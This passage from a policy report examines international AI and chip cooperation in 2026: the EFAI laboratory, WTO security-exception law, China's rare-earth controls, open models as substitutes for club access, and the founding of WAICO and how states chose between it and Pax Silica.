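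The leaders of Croatia, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden signed the Paris declaration (CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*). The declaration describes industrial projects but creates no joint programme to train a frontier model. According to Libnanews' *IA industrielle : huit groupes européens veulent concevoir leurs propres puces*, the participants still have to choose the first projects, divide the costs and find customers.

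A separate project launched the same day comes closer to joint development by states. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* reports that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland are setting up the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), whose non-profit laboratory should start work in 2027. A consortium of the states would own the laboratory and supply it with public computing time, while the laboratory would hire researchers and choose projects. This resembles the blueprint's advice to let governments supervise and managers decide. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* describes no voting rule for the consortium.

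The organisers value the first phase at over €1 billion. Private partners have pledged about €800 million of that over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help instead of cash. One of the two named partners is AMD, an American chip designer, so even this project relies partly on the United States.

The seven governments are also considering contributing 100 million hours of processor time a year, equal to about 11,400 processors running continuously. If all of them were H100s working at 40% of their rated speed, they would perform about 1.4 × 10^26 operations a year. By Belfield's figures, that is seven times the computation used to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and a seventh of Forethought's limit for work outside its project. Using the whole year's processor time on one model would leave none for other research.

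The laboratory instead plans to spend the money on models of the physical world, new training methods and tools for science, which private investors may consider too far from the market. Its founders promise open science but have not yet decided on licences for its results and model weights. If the laboratory publishes everything, American and Chinese companies will be able to use the work as freely as the seven states that paid for it.

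## How outsiders respond: trade law, countermeasures and substitutes

A state that a club leaves out can sue the members, restrict its own exports to them, turn to other suppliers or form its own group. China has tried all four since 2022. Few other outsiders could do the same, but Chinese chips, models and institutions may give them an alternative to joining the club.

### Equal treatment and the security exception

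The World Trade Organization (WTO) has more than 160 members, including China and the United States. Its main agreement on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), contains two rules that a club sharing chips would break almost by definition.

Article I requires a WTO member that gives an advantage to goods from or bound for one country to give the same advantage to all other members. The United States lets Nvidia ship advanced chips to Japan without a licence but usually requires one for Singapore, so it treats two members differently. Article XI bans export restrictions other than taxes and similar charges. It covers licences as well as outright bans, so a licence requirement can violate it even if it applies equally to every country.

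The usual defence is Article XXI, which lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must concern nuclear materials, concern arms or other goods that supply a military, or be taken in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States argues that the words "it considers" leave the whole judgement to the country using the exception. WTO dispute panels have rejected this reading since 2019.

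| Dispute | Measure | What the panel decided |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine against Russia, 2019 | Russian limits on goods crossing its territory | Panels can review whether an emergency exists. One did, and Russia won. |
| Qatar against Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Saudi measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from enforcing its rights, and a refusal to prosecute a pirate channel | An emergency existed, but the refusal to prosecute had nothing to do with it. |
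| China and others against the United States, 2022 | US tariffs on steel and aluminium | A worldwide glut of metal is not an emergency in international relations. |
| Hong Kong against the United States, 2022 | A US rule that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China" | The tensions were real but not grave enough. |

The United States appealed the rulings against it in both 2022 disputes. It has also blocked appointments to the WTO's appeal body, which has had too few judges to hear a case since December 2019. The rulings therefore have no legal effect.

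China filed its complaint against US chip controls on 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings. It cited both GATT rules, two provisions on publishing trade rules and administering them fairly, and the WTO agreements on investment, patents and services. According to Kanth (2022) in *Trade*, China accused Washington of stretching national security too far. A US spokesperson replied that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for security questions (TechNode, *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions*, 2022).

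The case has hardly moved since. In January 2026, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) still listed it as pending on its page about the dispute, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, and recorded no panel. The only later steps listed were US replies to Russia and Taiwan, which had asked to join the consultations. Taiwan cited its 26% share of world chip revenue, according to USTR.

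China may have little to gain from a WTO ruling. If China won, the United States could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot meet. A narrow reading of the security exception could also be used against China's own controls on minerals. In 2014 the United States, the European Union and Japan won a WTO case against Chinese export quotas on rare earths, and China now defends its newer restrictions on security grounds.

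The Hong Kong ruling suggests that a panel, if it did hear the case, would not count tension between Washington and Beijing as an emergency by itself. The United States would have a stronger argument under the clause about military supplies, since armed forces can use AI chips. That argument is weaker when the restrictions apply to friendly countries. Washington could say that a chip sold to Brazil might end up with the Chinese army, but this would be hard to argue if Washington withheld the chip only to make Brazil adopt a club's testing rules.

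America's partners are more exposed to WTO challenges than the United States is. China, the EU, Japan, Australia and the United Kingdom have agreed to let arbitrators hear appeals while the WTO's Appellate Body is not functioning. A Chinese complaint about Dutch or Japanese equipment controls could therefore reach a final ruling. If China won, it could ask for permission to retaliate.

### What members may keep for themselves

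A club could share many things without relying on the security exception. The table is a general reading of WTO rules, and the details would depend on how a club wrote its agreement.

| Benefit | Lawful for members alone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Secret test results, warnings, intelligence | Yes | WTO agreements do not cover information that governments give each other |
| Public contracts | Mostly | The WTO's procurement agreement binds only the states that signed it |
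| Use of a model over the internet | Probably | The services agreement mainly protects foreign suppliers, not foreign customers |
| Recognition of another country's tests | Yes, with a condition | Outsiders must get a chance to show that their tests are as good |
| Lower tariffs on chips | Rarely | They need a free-trade area that covers nearly all goods |
| Chips and chipmaking equipment without a licence | Only under the security exception | Articles I and XI |

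Trade law gives a government especially little protection against losing access to AI models. A state cut off as in June 2026 would struggle to name a WTO rule that Washington had broken.

Trager and colleagues' proposed ban on products made with uncertified AI would need a different defence, perhaps under GATT's exceptions for health and conservation. In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body let the United States bar shrimp from countries whose fishing rules did not protect sea turtles, but only after the US government had made its test of those rules more flexible and tried seriously to negotiate. A club that wrote its standards alone and imposed them on everyone else would struggle to meet those conditions.

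An open plurilateral agreement avoids the legal problem because its members extend the benefits to everyone. Under the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, a group of WTO members abolished tariffs on computers, chips and much chipmaking equipment, including goods imported from non-members. The founders waited to start until participants accounted for about 90% of world trade in these goods, so few large exporters could benefit without abolishing their own tariffs.

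A group could use this method for testing standards, incident reports and tariffs, but a state could then get those benefits without joining. The safest legal design would have two agreements, an open one that anyone could sign and a second one on chips and equipment that a smaller group would sign and defend on security grounds. Pax Silica has avoided the issue so far because its declarations grant members nothing that an outsider could claim.

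### Rare earths and the trade truce

China's mineral controls have had faster effects than its lawsuit. Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets, motors, weapons and, in small quantities, electronics. According to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91%. It also produces 99% of primary gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors.

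| Date | What China did |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, in retaliation for wider chip controls |
| April 2025 | Required licences to export seven heavier rare earths |
| October 2025 | Added more rare earths, battery technology and industrial diamonds, and claimed authority over foreign companies that use Chinese materials |
| November 2025 | Suspended the October measures and the December 2024 ban for a year |
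| 9 November 2026 | Extended the pause on the October measures to 10 January 2027 |
| 24 November 2026 | Extended the pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January 2027 |

The dates come mainly from The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The truce never covered the licensing requirements China introduced in April 2025. Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) suggested this was because Beijing wanted to keep a valuable bargaining chip.

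China's December 2024 ban targeted only the United States, while its rare-earth controls affected every country, including those with no part in American chip policy. News Ghana's *China Suspends Rare Earth Export Controls After Trump Xi Summit* suggests that Beijing may have miscalculated in October 2025 by confronting every country at once.

China can also pressure a single member. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, Beijing blocked exports from the company's factory in China. European carmakers soon ran short of simple chips.

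This kind of selective pressure is more dangerous for a club. If China refused magnets only to states that adopted a common list of restricted technologies, it would be using Nordhaus's method in reverse, by penalising states that join. The state in the first illustration of the joining condition gains only 1 from membership, so a Chinese penalty of more than 1 would keep it out.

China has already used its minerals to win a concession on technology. In return for China's pause of rare-earth controls in November 2025, the United States lowered tariffs and suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by restricted Chinese firms. The two governments made this deal between themselves, although the rare-earth controls had also affected Japan and Europe.

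China's leverage did not prevent the November 2026 rule on rented computing power. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the rule violated understandings between the two countries' leaders. Yet nine days after the US Commerce Department announced the rule, the Chinese ministry extended the pause on its minerals ban. Both pauses now end in January, a few weeks before data centres with large Chinese customers need their American licences. On the American side, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged China in early November to carry out its earlier promises "fully and immediately".

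If export bans encourage rival industries, that should be true of minerals as well as chips. The United States has signed mineral supply agreements with Australia, Japan, Malaysia and others. Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, has suggested that linking these in one plurilateral agreement with shared finance would make them work better, News Ghana reports. A club that guaranteed its members magnets would offer something many of them need, but new mines and refineries take years to build.

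Some possible reactions go beyond trade. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay against chip controls, warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed American companies were about to build AGI with Taiwanese chips. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely this is. But a club that made the stakes look higher to Beijing would increase the danger, and its members get most of their AI chips from Taiwan.

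### Chinese chips and open models as substitutes

An outsider that wants to do without a club needs another source of chips, models or both. Chinese chips are a weak substitute for now because Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's.

How much a country like Indonesia can rely on Chinese chips depends on how many are left over for export. Chinese companies have smuggled American chips on a large scale and rented others abroad, which suggests they do not have enough at home. Huawei could still supply a few prestigious projects overseas, but it could not equip dozens of countries.

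Openly published models are a much better substitute. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of them trailed the frontier by about four months. Anyone can download such a model, so an outsider doesn't need a club's permission or a promise of continued access from Beijing.

The estimate is an average of general ability, and the lag can be longer or shorter for a particular task. Measurements by Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, cover only cyber tasks. The gap also looks smaller if one ignores developers' unreleased models. An outsider with few chips can make only limited use of any model it downloads.

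Four months can still matter to defenders, who need time to repair their software before attackers have similar tools. A club could give its members that head start if they received the tools promptly. The EU's cybersecurity agency waited 90 days after the June directive, about three-quarters of the average lag reported by Epoch AI.

The supply of open models is not guaranteed either. Xi Jinping has promoted them as a Chinese alternative to American technology. But Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of the country's leading models, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. New limits would leave outsiders with the older models they have already downloaded.

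### Do controls slow a rival or build up its industry?

The Cairo Review essay argues that chip controls have failed. Its evidence is that the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models in late 2024 and early 2025 despite the controls, and that Huawei is rebuilding the entire chip supply chain inside China. It adds that the controls have cost Western chip and equipment firms hundreds of billions of dollars, some of which would have paid for research.

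Defenders of the controls argue that the same companies are short of chips. The essay itself quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited compute. Anthropic gains from restrictions on its Chinese rivals, but Huawei's small chip output gives his claim some support.

Both sides can be right, because one describes total compute and the other describes domestic production. In an invented example, a country imports 100 units of compute a year and makes 5, with domestic output growing by 20% a year. Controls then cut imports to 40 units. Domestic firms immediately sell 10 units instead of 5, and with less foreign competition their output grows by 50% a year.

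| Year | Total without controls | Total with controls | Made at home with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 105 | 50 | 10 |
| After 4 years | 110 | 91 | 51 |
| After 5 years | 112 | 116 | 76 |

The controls immediately double domestic production but still halve the country's supply. They backfire only in the fifth year, or in the thirteenth if imports would have grown by 30% a year in both cases because foreign chips kept improving. A government that expects AI to transform military power within three years would accept either outcome, but one that expects slow change might not.

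The available data can show how many chips Huawei makes, how many of them work and how far Chinese models lag, but not what would have happened without the controls. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first broad American restrictions, so some of the industry's growth would have happened anyway. Beijing also created part of Huawei's protected market by discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's H20 in 2025, after Washington had allowed sales to resume.

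The lag in models is even harder to interpret. Without controls, the four-month lag might have been two months, or it might have been the same, because Chinese developers learn from published research and from the answers of American models. The figures do rule out the strongest claims for and against controls. Controls have not kept China out of frontier AI, and after four years of them China still does not make enough chips of its own.

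### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China has also founded a rival institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*). By 12 August it had 38 founding members, none from the G7 or the EU.

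Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, describes the WAICO agreement in Kommersant. Any state can join, and each member has one vote on the organization's council. The council tries to reach consensus and, if it can't, decides by a two-thirds majority. WAICO covers only civilian AI. It has a secretariat in Shanghai but no permanent body of independent scientists and no compulsory way to settle disputes.

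Small states therefore have more formal power in WAICO than in Forethought's proposed project, where the United States could block any decision. But equal votes may give them little influence if the host country drafts the proposals and funds the organisation. Sytnik notes that the agreement lets WAICO accept donations from governments, companies and individuals, sets no limit on how much one donor may give, and requires no public register of donations.

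In June, a month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues compared the plan with 14 other bodies and texts in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026). They scored the breadth of each one's membership from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a universal body. A second score adds emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracts emphasis on rights and safety. A third gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

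| Body or text | Who may join | Breadth | Orientation | Machinery (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI | Any state | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club members | 0.40 | +2.0 | 1 |
| Global Partnership on AI | States with shared values | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | States with shared values | 0.25 | −1.0 | 3 |
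| G7 Hiroshima process | States with shared values | 0.30 | −1.5 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | EU members | 0.33 | −2.0 | 5 |

According to the study, no existing organisation combined universal membership with a focus on development and no test of values. The only other text to combine them was China's own 2023 declaration. None of the eight Western or like-minded bodies put the gap between rich and poor countries at the centre of its work, so WAICO addresses a real omission.

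The orientation score is less convincing. It treats development and safety as opposites, so a body that pursues both can get the same score as one that pursues neither, as the UN's score of zero shows. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they did not check whether other readers would score the texts the same way. They also scored WAICO from a statement of intent, but several of the other bodies from finished legal texts.

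The low score for machinery is out of date. WAICO now has a charter, voting rules, a defined membership and, at least on paper, a secretariat, so it would get four points. Its agreement also provides for annual contributions, which might earn it the fifth. China has since ratified the agreement, according to a Foreign Ministry briefing summarised in a personal blog post, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026). Many other founders have not finished ratifying.

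Guey and colleagues also predicted that WAICO would attract mostly developing countries, set no political condition for entry and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI. The first two predictions have held, and so has the third as far as the published names show, though Brazil and Serbia belonged to both.

WAICO is a plurilateral agreement, not a club, by the definitions used here. Xi has offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), but nothing indicates that the places are reserved for members. Even if they all went to the other 37 founders, each would get about 27 a year. China has also promised centres for applying AI and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, but none of these offers replaces a large data centre.

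### Beijing's reply and the states in between

On 16 November, the day after ten states signed the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity". She said nobody should draw lines along ideological differences, Tseng reports. She made no threat. China reserved its threat of countermeasures for the American rule on rented chips, which directly affects Chinese companies.

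Chinese scholars had been criticising the idea of a democratic coalition since June. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) argues that Amodei's mandatory tests would burden small companies and open-source developers more than Anthropic, which already pays for such work. It also objects that Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only in domestic use, although they are also dangerous abroad. The second objection is a fair challenge to a coalition that claims to protect everyone.

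Beijing has invited its rivals to join WAICO. In October it approached the European Commission, according to a Brussels report relayed by the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az. In November its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, publicly invited the United States (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*). The invitations require little of China and make Pax Silica look closed by comparison.

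Washington has considered the opposite approach, making governments choose between initiatives. In August, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter warning the 35 signatories of the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside" membership of initiatives with conflicting expectations. If the department sent the letter and meant it, Pax Silica would have its first explicit admission rule, though the rule would concern a state's other memberships, not its democracy or safety laws. A Chinese analyst quoted in Global Times' *US AI take‑sides draft fuels tech split, a futile geopolitical gamble* called this an attempt to draw a "digital curtain". Global Times is a state newspaper, but governments on good terms with both sides have their own reasons to dislike having to choose.

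Their decisions so far do not follow a simple division between rich and poor or democratic and authoritarian.

- **India** joined Pax Silica and stayed out of WAICO. Sytnik says it wants to speak for developing countries itself, while Ludovika, a Hungarian university's website, points to the membership of Pakistan, which used Chinese weapons in its last conflict with India.
- **Brazil and Indonesia** helped to found WAICO and are not on the lists of Pax Silica members. Both also need American licences for advanced chips under the November rule. So does Singapore, which had not joined WAICO, so membership there cannot be the whole explanation.
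- **Saudi Arabia** joined neither and buys American chips under its own deals.
- **Bangladesh** chose to be an observer at WAICO, and **Singapore**, a founder of Pax Silica, was still considering China's invitation in the autumn.
- **Kazakhstan** joined both.

Joining both Pax Silica and WAICO makes sense while neither demands much of its members. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) found nothing in Kazakhstan's official summary of the WAICO agreement about sharing data, computing power or controlled technology. An American official could reasonably worry about a data centre that had to follow both groups' future standards. A uranium mine would give less cause for worry, and Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, said in January that minerals are less sensitive than chipmaking.

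Kazakhstan also has bargaining power, since it mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of what American reactor operators bought. Expelling it from Pax Silica would punish one of the suppliers that the coalition was meant to secure, so Washington's threat is less believable than it would be against a country with nothing the United States needs.
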